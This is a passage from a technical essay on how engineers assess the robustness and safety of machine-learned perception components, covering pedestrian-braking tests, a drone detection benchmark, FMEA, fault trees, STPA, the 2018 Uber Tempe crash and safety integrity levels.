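$$r(x_0) = \sup\{\varepsilon : f(x) = f(x_0) \text{ whenever } \max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon\}$$

Suppose a toy detector calculates the score 2*a* − *b* from two brightness values, *a* and *b*, and reports a person if the score exceeds 0.3. For *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, the score is 0.7, which is 0.4 above the threshold. If each value can change by up to ε, the score can fall by at most 3ε, so the detector still reports a person if ε is below 0.4/3, or about 0.13. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

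Real networks have many layers with non-linear steps between them. *Abstract interpretation* can handle this by carrying a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Simple versions ignore that two values may rise and fall together, so the ranges come out wider than they should. If the final range stays above the threshold, the engineer has proved that the detector cannot fail on the inputs covered. Otherwise, either the detector can fail or the calculation was too coarse.

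### What each method leaves unproved

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 sorts methods for assessing robustness into three groups and recommends that engineers state their robustness goals and choose their metrics before they test.

*Statistical methods* apply a mathematical test to a set of data and can attach a level of confidence to the result. That confidence extends only to inputs like those in the sample. If the sample consists of images with artificial fog, extending the result to real fog on a motorway takes a separate argument.

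*Formal methods* prove that a property holds throughout a defined region of inputs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), the second part of the series, recognises three possible results: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. A proof establishes that the output stays the same near $x_0$, but not that the output at $x_0$ is right. It also covers only the changes it was defined for. Moving an image sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of a coat white. That is the largest change a pixel can undergo, so the moved image lies far outside a radius of a few grey levels, although it looks the same to a person. The proof may also fail to hold if the vehicle's computer calculates with fewer digits than the engineers assumed, so the draft third part calls for another assessment when deployment changes the arithmetic.

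*Empirical methods* rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. They include field trials and benchmarks, and can test the whole machine with real light and a real lens. However, a field trial usually covers few cases and is not enough by itself to explain why the machine failed. The groups overlap, since a benchmark on corrupted images is an empirical method in this scheme but its results are given as statistical metrics.

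### The reflective-clothing test

On 9 January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, released *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025). Kidd and Spivey drove three 2023 cars, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin that crossed the road at night. All three cars had camera-based emergency braking, and two of the systems also used radar. The testers recorded how much each system reduced the car's speed before impact.

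The testers varied the direction of crossing, the street lighting and the clothing. Average lighting at the crossing was 0, 10 or 20 lux; US federal guidance recommends 20. The mannequin wore black, white, a reflective running jacket over black, or black with reflective strips three centimetres wide on the limbs and major joints. Such strips help human drivers recognise a walking person by the movement of the joints. There were 24 combinations with low-beam headlights, and two more with high beams and black clothing. Each car had up to three runs per combination, or fewer if the result was clear sooner.

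The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 runs. The Subaru did so in 2% of its runs, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. Clothing had the clearest effect on the Mazda. With 20 lux of lighting and the mannequin in black, it lost 84% of its speed on average. With the reflective strips added, it did not slow down at all under any lighting. The Honda braked for black or white clothing once there was some street lighting, but never for the jacket or the strips. The Subaru's only collision was with the mannequin wearing the strips.

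This is a clear robustness failure, since only the strips changed while the road, the speed and the mannequin stayed the same. However, the headline of IIHS's release, *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), is broader than the data support. Without street lighting, the Mazda cut its speed by 53% for the reflective jacket and 30% for plain black clothing. The strips worsened the Mazda's performance, while both kinds of reflective clothing worsened the other car's.

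Kidd and Spivey do not know why the strips had this effect. They suggest that the systems may have registered bright segments instead of a complete human form, and conclude that either the hardware is insufficient or the algorithms are "too brittle". Because they tested whole cars, they cannot tell whether the detector missed the mannequin or a later stage discarded the detection. They also tested the strips on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on fluorescent fabric, which might restore the outline. With three cars and at most three runs per combination, they ran no statistical tests.

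Earlier ratings had not predicted the result. According to AutoInformed's *high visibility clothing thwarts crash avoidance systems*, IIHS had given the Forester its top rating for night-time pedestrian braking and the CR-V the "advanced" rating. The dummies in that standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey fear that fixed requirements for the dummies may encourage carmakers to design narrowly for the test.

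### Person detection from drones

A benchmark can cover far more conditions than a test track. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) examined three detectors that search drone images for missing people. It used two sets of images taken in clear, calm conditions: HERIDAL, which shows wilderness from high altitude, and SARD, which shows actors playing injured or lost people from lower down. It tested each detector on the clean images and under nine simulated disturbances, including smoke, dust, rain, blur and low light, at three strengths each. This made 28 conditions per detector and data set, or 168 combinations in total.

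Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose each detector's confidence threshold on clean images and kept it fixed, because an operator cannot adjust it for every patch of smoke during a search. The table gives results for one detector, YOLOv11, on the clean baseline and under six other conditions at their greatest strength.

| Condition | People found, HERIDAL | People found, SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 76.9% | 89.1% |
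| Water glare | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| Smoke | 40.7% | 39.1% |
| Dust | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| Rain | 5.6% | 85.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.3% | 47.8% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

All three detectors found nobody in the darkest images, although the simulated light was that of dim dusk, not night. Lowering the threshold would not have helped much, because a measure that covers every threshold also fell almost to zero. Vinaykumar and Kamasani then ran YOLOv11 on 300 real night images, where it found 2 of 759 people. Those images show lit city streets, not the countryside, so part of that failure is due to the change of scene.

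The large differences for rain and blur partly result from the experimental design. The simulation scaled blur length with image size, so it smeared the large HERIDAL images over 100 pixels and the small SARD images over 16, although the people in both were mostly a similar size in pixels. A figure for robustness to blur is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the target.

The missed people also left no trace in the output, and the remaining boxes mostly stayed on the person. An operator looking at a frame without boxes cannot tell whether the area is empty or the detector has stopped working. Glare also raised one detector's false alarms on SARD from 33 to 655. In a car, such false alarms could cause needless braking.

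More training helped only in part. After Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained the detectors on the two milder levels of darkness, the share of people found in the darkest SARD images rose from zero to between 6% and 19%. One detector, RT-DETR, became noticeably worse in 17 of the 24 conditions unrelated to darkness. The retrained YOLOv11 found 4 of the 759 people in the real night images, up from 2.

Cars often combine cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, so that one sensor can make up for the other. Liu and colleagues tested six detectors that use both sensors under 16 types of corruption. The detectors coped well when some camera images or some laser echoes were missing, but much less well when both were. Is-Fusion had the best score on uncorrupted data and retained 62% of it on average. CMT scored about one point lower out of 100 on uncorrupted data but retained 67%.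 Fog made little difference down to a visibility of 150 metres but cut the scores sharply at 50 metres, so a test with only moderate fog would have missed the drop.

Newer designs do better. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a score of 68.5 under 20 types of corruption, compared with 74.9 on clean data, although on a different benchmark. Its gains were modest when a disturbance degraded both sensors at once.

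### Is it a specification problem?

Pai argues that failures on disturbed or abnormal inputs come from an inadequate definition of the operational design domain and of how often each kind of input occurs in it. Pai compares this with conventional airborne software. If a program crashes when an airspeed sensor sends a negative number, engineers treat the crash as a gap in the requirements, which didn't state how the program should handle negative numbers. They add the requirement, change the code and test it. Similarly, the domain of a learned component should include unusual and extreme inputs as well as normal ones. Failures on all of them would then count towards one error rate, which Pai proposes to divide into a part due to poor robustness and a part due to poor generalisation.

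Some of the evidence fits this view. Schweighofer and colleagues list inadequate domain definitions among the recurring problems in their audits. If the carmakers' requirements described pedestrians who look much like the standard mannequin, the IIHS result would also reflect a gap in the specification. The drone detectors were first trained only on clear images, and they improved somewhat in darkness when their training included dark images.

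No description of a domain lists every disturbance. Even the nine disturbances in the drone benchmark, each absent or present at one of three strengths, allow 262,144 combinations, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested only single disturbances. ISO/IEC's draft third part allows for omissions by having developers first derive disturbances from the domain and also work backwards from field failures to find categories that nobody had thought of.

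Pai has a good reply, because an engineer can define a domain without listing its contents. The domain can be whatever a camera on a certain type of car records on certain roads over a year, and the engineer can draw a random sample from those recordings. The sample then contains reflective strips and wet leaves on the lens in their natural proportions, whether or not anyone has named them. Schweighofer and colleagues also call for defining the domain statistically and testing on independent samples from it.

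This answers the objection in principle, but rare disturbances hardly appear in a sample of practical size. Real images of bad conditions are scarce even when researchers look for them. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions a collection of real foggy scenes with only 101 images. The boundary of a domain can also be unclear. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025), images with light fog were barely distinguishable from normal ones, so the data had no clear boundary on which to base a rule that excludes fog.

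A single error rate also hides failures under particular conditions, which robustness tests are meant to reveal. Suppose 1% of a car's images show dense fog, and its detector misses half of the pedestrians in those images and 2% in the rest. The overall miss rate is about 2.5%, which might be within its limit despite the failures in fog. Pai's division of the error rate would help only if engineers also set a limit for each condition.

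The analogy with software is weakest for repairs, because requiring a detector to find people in darkness does not produce one that can, as the retraining experiment showed. Engineers may not even know which property of the input to specify. In the drone benchmark, the strongest smoke and the strongest dust reduced image contrast to nearly the same level, but YOLOv11 found 39% of the people on SARD in smoke and 6% in dust. A requirement based on contrast would have treated the two conditions alike, and only testing the finished model revealed the difference.

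The analogy also fits crafted inputs badly. An image with a tiny malicious change still shows an ordinary street, so it belongs to any sensible domain. But it practically never occurs by chance, so a sample of normal driving would not include it. Describing streets better would not remove the weakness in the network.

Pai is therefore right about responsibility but not, in general, about the cause. A developer should not be able to dismiss a failure in fog by calling fog an abnormal input that the error rate need not cover. The developer has to include fog in the domain and meet the error limit there, or exclude it and make sure that the machine detects fog in operation. Exclusion is easy for the drones, since a light sensor can tell the operator that it is too dark for the detector. Carmakers cannot exclude reflective strips, because they cannot choose what people wear when they cross the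 road.

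## How an error becomes harm outside the system

A wrong output leads to harm only through further events, some in the machine and some around it, and engineers can try to intervene at each one. Nobody was hurt when the Mazda in the reflective-clothing test drove into the mannequin. On a public road, the same failure to brake could kill a pedestrian, or go unnoticed if the pedestrian had waited at the kerb.

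On the warehouse forklift, the sequence might start when the detector reports an empty aisle while a worker is kneeling in it. The controller therefore leaves the drive motor on, and the forklift reaches the worker, who does not notice it or cannot get up in time. A laser scanner that cuts the drive, a planned turn into another aisle or a shout from a colleague would have prevented the injury. If nothing prevents it, the forklift's speed and load largely determine how serious the injury is.

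An error can harm property and the environment in the same way. Suppose the detector also detects obstacles and mistakes a steel drum for open floor, and the forklift drives a fork through the drum. The same error can cause different harm depending on what the drum holds and where it stands. If it holds water, the operator has to replace the drum, but if it holds solvent and there is a floor drain nearby, the solvent may reach a river.

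A correct detection can still lead to harm if it comes too late. If the forklift is travelling at two metres per second and brakes at 1 m/s², it needs three metres to stop, including the one metre it covers during its half-second processing delay. It stops two metres short of a worker first detected at five metres, but hits a worker first detected at two metres at about 1.4 metres per second. At four metres per second it needs ten metres to stop, so even detection at five metres is too late.

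### A failure modes table for the person detector

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) works forwards along this path. Engineers take one component at a time, list the ways it can go wrong (its *failure modes*), and trace each one to its effect on the whole machine. The table shows this analysis for the forklift's person detector.

| Failure mode | Effect on the forklift | Harmless case | Dangerous case |
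|---|---|---|---|
| Missed person | It drives on | The person is behind a fence | The person is kneeling in the aisle |
| Late detection | It brakes with too little room | It is creeping into a loading bay | It is coming round a corner at full speed |
| Wrong position | It brakes too early, too late or not at all | The reported position is too close, so it stops early | The reported position is in the next aisle |
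| Unstable identity | It loses the person's speed and direction | The person is standing still beside the path | The person is walking into the path |
| False detection | It stops for nothing | The aisle is empty | Another truck is following closely, or the load is top-heavy |

An identity is unstable when the detector labels the same person a worker in one image, a trolley in the next and a worker again in the third. Most such machines also use a *tracker*, software that links detections over time and works out where an object is heading. If the tracker treats every change of label as a new object, it has to start tracking again each time.

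The last two columns differ only in the surroundings, so the detector's developers cannot fill them in without knowing where the forklift will work. Sometimes the machine's own state affects whether an error causes harm. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), concerns Zoox's driverless vehicles. A vehicle that was stationary or moving at less than half a metre per second could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. Zoox considered the risk absent at higher speeds, partly because its software was very unlikely to lose track of people while the vehicle was moving.

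### What FMEA finds and what it misses

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is useful for learned components because a detector can be wrong about a person in an image in only a few ways. Engineers can therefore list nearly all the effects of its errors, even though they cannot list every image on which it will fail. For a classifier, which assigns each object to one of several classes, they can treat every possible confusion as a failure mode. Four classes, such as person, truck, pallet and floor marking, give twelve confusions. If the classifier mistakes a person for a floor marking, the forklift keeps moving. If it mistakes a person for a truck, the forklift may brake, but it will expect the person to stay in a lane as a truck would. An accuracy score that counts all twelve confusions equally does not show these differences.

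A *process FMEA* examines the steps of making a product instead of the product's parts. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 has a clause on process FMEA for offline training, which is training that ends before the machine goes into service. One step for the forklift's detector is dividing the images into training and test sets. If neighbouring frames of the same video end up in both, the test score will be too high and a weak detector may pass. Another step is compressing the finished model to fit the forklift's computer, which may make it miss some distant workers. Repeating the test on that computer would reveal these misses. The predicted effects are less specific than for a physical part, because an engineer can predict that poor labels will cause more misses but usually not which people the detector will miss.

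Engineers normally also rate each failure mode by how severe it is, how often it happens and how easy it is to notice. For a relay, the frequency can come from field records. The frequency of "missed person" depends on how often people kneel, how dark the aisles are and what the workers wear, so a figure from one warehouse may be wrong for another.

The main weakness of FMEA is that analysts examine failures one at a time, within components. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give an example that analysts would easily miss this way. An AI maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, although no part seems to have failed by itself. Pan and colleagues therefore extend FMEA from components to the loop in which an AI system acts, its conduct, and the network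 and organisation around it. Analysts can then enter such a case in the table, but only if they think of it.

### Fault trees

In a *fault tree*, engineers put the accident at the top and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. For the forklift, the top event is "forklift hits worker". It happens only if a worker is in the path *and* the forklift does not stop in time *and* the worker does not step aside. The forklift does not stop in time if the detector misses the worker *or* reports them too late *or* the brakes fail. Unlike an FMEA table, the tree shows which events have to coincide, and engineers can assign probabilities to its lowest events, as they do for aircraft braking systems.

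Learned components are hard to represent in a cause tree, both as root causes at the bottom and at the "and" connections. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) draw a cause tree for a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The hazard arises when perception software wrongly judges a road suitable and drivers let go although they still need to steer. They trace the misjudgment to a hidden problem in what the model learned. A conventional tree would end in something like a broken wire, which has a known failure rate and a known remedy, but a "learning problem" has neither. Their remedy is a check outside the model, in which the car must use several different kinds of sensing to confirm that it is on a suitable road.

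Engineers can multiply the probabilities at an "and" connection only if the events are independent. Suppose that a forklift has two cameras, each with its own detector, and that each detector misses one worker in 100. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same worker once in 10,000 encounters. Now suppose that all the misses happen in the 2% of encounters in dark aisles, where each detector independently misses half of the workers. Each detector still misses one worker in 100 overall, but both miss the same worker once in 200 encounters, which is 50 times as often. The tree looks the same in both cases unless someone adds darkness as a shared cause.

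A tree also represents degree and sequence poorly. Its events either happen or do not, but a reported position can be off by ten centimetres or by two metres. A miss rate at the bottom of the tree does not show whether the missed frames were scattered or consecutive.

### Unsafe control actions

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from control loops rather than failures. Analysts draw the machine as a set of these loops, with controllers, actuators, sensors, people and surroundings. For each command, they then look for *unsafe control actions*, cases where giving or withholding the command leads to a hazard. Abbaspour and colleagues note that the aerospace and car industries use STPA widely because it covers breakdowns as well as insufficiencies.

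It is unsafe for the controller to withhold the forklift's brake command when a worker is in the path, or to give it when a truck is following closely. The command can also come too late or end too soon, as when the detector stops detecting a kneeling worker and the stationary forklift sets off again. For each case, the analysts write scenarios that could cause it and a constraint that rules it out. For example, the forklift may not set off after a stop until the scanner has confirmed a clear path. This constraint applies regardless of why the detector lost the worker.

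STPA can uncover accidents in which every part works as designed, but it provides no probabilities, so it cannot show whether a detector is good enough. A scenario such as "the controller does not brake because the detector missed the worker" is a starting point for analysing the learned component, and analysts still need tests to find out whether darkness, posture or clothing causes the miss. The result also depends on the diagram, because analysts who leave out the night supervisor will not find the hazards that the supervisor's instructions create.

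### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), documents each step from the system's wrong output to her death.

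The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software, radar, lidar and cameras. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The software assigned each object to a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted its path from the typical goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

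| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None, at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other in turn | Standing still and along the left lane in turn | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
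| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking withheld |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, gentle slowing planned |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel |

The car hit her at 63 km/h. Its sensors had detected her more than 100 metres away, and the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

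The software's changing classifications of the pedestrian were a performance insufficiency. They would have done less damage if the software had not been designed to discard her earlier positions, which showed her moving steadily towards the car's lane. The software was also not designed to assign the goal of crossing the street to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, which was an insufficiency of specification. This insufficiency was avoidable, because Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

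NTSB is not entirely consistent about how these links connect. In one passage it says the software did not class her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. In another it says the software could identify pedestrians but would not assume that they might cross. The software worked as written in both versions, but the second fits the described design better because the crosswalk rule concerned paths, not classes.

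The software also withheld braking by design. Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, to check whether the hazard was real. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software slowed the car gently and sounded an alert, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

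By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car needed about 27 metres to stop from 70 km/h at 7 m/s², and it had about 22 metres left when the software recognised the emergency. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 30 km/h. But under the build-up limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach that deceleration, and only 1.2 seconds were available, so the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 57 km/h. Removing the one-second wait would therefore have achieved little unless Uber also relaxed the build-up limit. After the crash, Uber removed the wait, raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, and allowed hard braking to soften an impact.

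The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies designed it this way because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them, and the car hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Uber solved both problems before it resumed testing that December.

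The operator was the only remaining safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds before the impact until one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Uber's management had made inattention more likely and harder to notice by cutting the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017 and rarely reviewing video recordings of the operators.

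The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It did not list the system's changing classifications as either, which makes sense for a test vehicle, whose developers must expect wrong outputs. The investigators did find that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's known limits. The operator's lapse was decisive only because Uber had made her the main protection in emergencies, and people predictably fail at watching a machine that usually works.

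An FMEA of the perception software could have listed "unstable identity" as a failure mode, but only someone who knew that the path prediction discarded earlier positions would have recognized its effect. An STPA might have found the withheld brake command and the missing alert, since both are flaws in a control loop. These judgments are made in hindsight, and Uber had no formal safety plan at the time that required either analysis.

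### Harm from false alarms

Uber suppressed braking because it feared that false alarms would make its cars brake hard unnecessarily. Such braking does injure people. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) records an investigation into sudden braking by Zoox's driverless cars. Two motorcyclists were injured when they ran into cars that had braked unexpectedly (Claims Journal, 2025). Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles. One of the two problems the recall corrected could occur when a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk.

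In this case the person harmed is behind the car, where the detector may not be meant to look. A motorcyclist following at 50 km/h who needs one second to react travels 14 metres before braking. If both vehicles then brake equally hard, a ten-metre gap is too short and a twenty-metre gap is more than enough.

The number of false alarms is a poor measure of the harm they cause. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) states that the regulator and Tesla received reports that 25,900 of 695,000 cars had slowed down for no visible reason. The cars typically lost 16 to 32 km/h within one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. The regulator identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard.

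NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 trucks made by Daimler Truck North America, whose braking systems may misidentify an object and stop the truck unexpectedly. Only 347 reports may relate to the suspected defect, but 24 of them involve a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Tesla's cars drew about 27 times as many reports per vehicle. The comparison is loose because people are more likely to report a crash than a moment of slowing, and the truck reports are unproven. The regulator does not state whether the trucks use learned models. Even so, how serious a false alarm is depends on how hard the vehicle brakes, whether the driver can override it and who is behind the vehicle.

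The same dependence appears among Cruise's driverless taxis. NHTSA counted 7,632 reports of hard braking, with ten crashes and four injuries, or roughly one crash per 760 reports. The reports include justified braking, so this ratio does not measure the risk posed by a false alarm. Cruise's cars also sometimes stopped and stayed where they were. None of these stops that were reviewed caused a crash, but according to GM Authority, NHTSA found that the risk depended heavily on where the car stood and whether its hazard lights came on. Standing still is therefore not a safe state everywhere, and particularly not in a traffic lane at night.

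### An industrial death

A wrong output can also start a dangerous movement, not just fail to stop one. In November 2023, a robot at a pepper-sorting plant in South Korea seized a man who was checking its sensor and crushed him against a conveyor belt. He died in hospital. The news agency Yonhap reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes of peppers it was meant to lift onto pallets.

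The path from the error to the injury is the same whether the robot recognised boxes with a trained model or a simple sensor. The failure modes table would list the error as "person taken for a box". In an empty cell, the same robot could mistake a shadow for a box and close its gripper on air. An emergency stop would also have had a different effect than on the forklift, because an arm that stops while pressing on a person keeps that person trapped.

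### Task failure and safety failure

A *task failure* occurs when a machine does not achieve its goal, and a *safety failure* occurs when it breaks a safety requirement. Either can happen without the other. A forklift that stands in a corner all day has failed at its task but endangered nobody. Another may deliver every pallet on time after passing ten centimetres from a worker's back.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, measured how often robots fail a task without violating safety rules, or complete it while violating them. They tested two trained robot controllers in a simulator on six tasks, such as handing a block from one arm to the other or opening a microwave. In 1,600 runs they introduced a fault, for instance by hiding an object from the robot's view, making it slippery, delaying an arm or altering the instruction. They used separate rules to check for task completion and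 safety violations.

The robots violated a safety requirement in 699 of these runs. In another 370, or 23%, they failed at the task without any recorded violation, so counting every failed task as dangerous would have overstated the danger. In a separate comparison of three ways of choosing the tests, the robot completed its task despite a violation in 281 of 1,661 valid runs, or 17%, which would have been missed if completed tasks were assumed to be safe.

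In one such run, Tian and colleagues changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot broke a safety rule by releasing the container in the wrong place, but it eventually met the condition for success. A tester who checked only the final position would have missed the violation. Tian and colleagues repeated the run ten times with different random choices by the controller, and each time the robot broke the rule and still succeeded.

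These figures describe rule violations in a simulator, not injuries. Putting a container down more than five centimetres from the centre of a plate harms someone only if, for example, the container holds acid or a hand is underneath. One of the eight faults, an early release during a handover, led to a violation in all 200 of its runs, probably because releasing an object too early is almost the same thing as the violation. Without that fault, the share of runs with a violation falls from 44% to 36%. The 600 runs without an injected fault produced no violations, so the percentages depend on the chosen faults and do not indicate how often such robots would behave unsafely in a factory.

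## Rating the harm and setting the required safety integrity

Safety standards grade a function by the harm that could follow if it fails, because a function that prevents deaths has to be more dependable than one that prevents bruises. The grade limits how often the hardware may fail and determines how strictly the developers have to work. Industry, aviation and road vehicles have separate grading schemes, all developed before safety functions used trained models.

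### Safety integrity levels in industry

The IEC defines *safety integrity* as the probability that a system performs its safety functions satisfactorily under all stated conditions within a stated period. The required probability depends on the *necessary risk reduction*, the gap between the risk of the unprotected machine and the tolerable risk. IEC 61508 has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest.

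The form of the limit depends on how often the machine needs the function. If it needs the function at most once a year, as with a fuel cut-off for an overheating boiler, the limit is on the probability that the function fails when needed. If it needs the function more often or all the time, the limit is on the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed (at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more often or continuous) |
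|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

In the made-up warehouse with separate aisles, a worker gets in the forklift's way five times a year, so the hourly column applies. One worker in 50 fails to step aside, and the tolerable rate is one collision in 1,000 years. The protective stop may therefore fail at most once in 20 years, provided that staff take the forklift out of service after the first failure. Twenty years of round-the-clock operation are about 175,000 hours, so the limit is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, or SIL 1. A detector that missed one worker in 100 would use up this allowance, leaving no margin for failures of the relays and brakes.

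IEC does not prescribe a level for any particular function. The required level depends on the tolerable risk, which companies set by considering the law, regulators' guidance and discussions with the people affected. The target is normally stricter for members of the public than for employees. If the same forklift worked in a supermarket car park and the tolerable rate were ten times lower, its protective stop would need SIL 2.

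The bands stop at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ because the IEC considers these values the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. Engineers can check only the hardware part of a safety integrity level by calculation, because the likelihood of systematic failures is a matter of judgement.

Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a safety equipment maker's summary of the machinery standard of that name, lists the same hourly bands for SIL 1 to SIL 3 and explicitly applies them to dangerous random hardware failures. The standard also sets conditions on the structure of the hardware. If fewer than 60% of a circuit's possible failures are harmless or detected, a single circuit is not allowed unless it uses well-tried components, and a design that can tolerate one fault reaches SIL 1 at most.

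### Failure conditions in civil aviation

Aviation authorities start from what a failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. The US Federal Aviation Administration calls these outcomes *failure conditions*, and its guide for makers of large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts them into five classes.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
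|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress and possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew can no longer work reliably, or a few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

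The strictest limit, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition, dates back to Concorde. British officials wanted the probability of all such conditions together to stay below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. The FAA keeps this limit because aircraft designed with it have been acceptably safe in service, but stresses that it is not a target for the accident rate.

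A low probability is not enough for the catastrophic class, because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe. If a wrong output counts as a failure, an aircraft maker could not rely on one trained model to avert a crash without some other protection, however well the model scored in tests.

The FAA accepts exhaustive testing as a way to find design errors in simple systems. For complex systems, it recommends *development assurance*, a planned set of reviews and checks that gets stricter as the possible effects get worse. Pai explains that engineers have applied the probability limits only to hardware, because the software guidelines, by design, do not use failure probabilities.

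Pai applies the scheme to a trained detector that recognises no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew. A lost or false warning counts as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour, because the pilots also watch for the signs. Pai leaves the system's automatic braking out of the rating. If an aircraft relied on the detector alone, a missed sign could have worse effects, and the limit would be stricter for the same detector. The FAA does not require a calculation for minor conditions, so Pai requires more evidence for the learned component than a manufacturer would have to provide for conventional equipment.

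### Automotive safety integrity levels

Carmakers use the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) of ISO 26262. Engineers pair a hazardous behaviour of the car with a driving situation and rate the pair for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). Severity is how serious the injuries would be. Exposure is how often the situation arises, regardless of how often the system fails in it. Controllability is how well the people involved, including pedestrians and other drivers, can still avoid the harm. The percentages and frequencies below are guide values.

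| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year, or under 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Monthly or more, or 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% avoid harm |
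| 4 | | Almost every trip, or over 10% of driving time | |

A table in the standard, which Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, assigns an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) to each combination of the three classes. Engineers can get the same result by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level. A sum of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives *QM* (quality management), which means ordinary quality control is enough. An event with a 0 in any class needs no ASIL.

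Abbaspour and colleagues list unintended airbag deployment as a typical ASIL D event, failed brake lights as ASIL B, and the loss of both rear lights as ASIL A.

### Rating a missed pedestrian

As an example, suppose a car has automatic emergency braking that relies on a camera and a trained person detector. The car is travelling through town at 50 km/h when a pedestrian crosses its lane, and the system does not brake. The ratings that follow are judgements, and another team might choose differently.

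1. **Severity.** A pedestrian hit at 50 km/h may well die, so the event is S3.
2. **Exposure.** Most drivers have to brake for someone in their lane at least once a month, but not on every trip, so it is E3.
3. **Controllability.** A driver who is watching sees the pedestrian and brakes, as in a car without the system, so it is C1.
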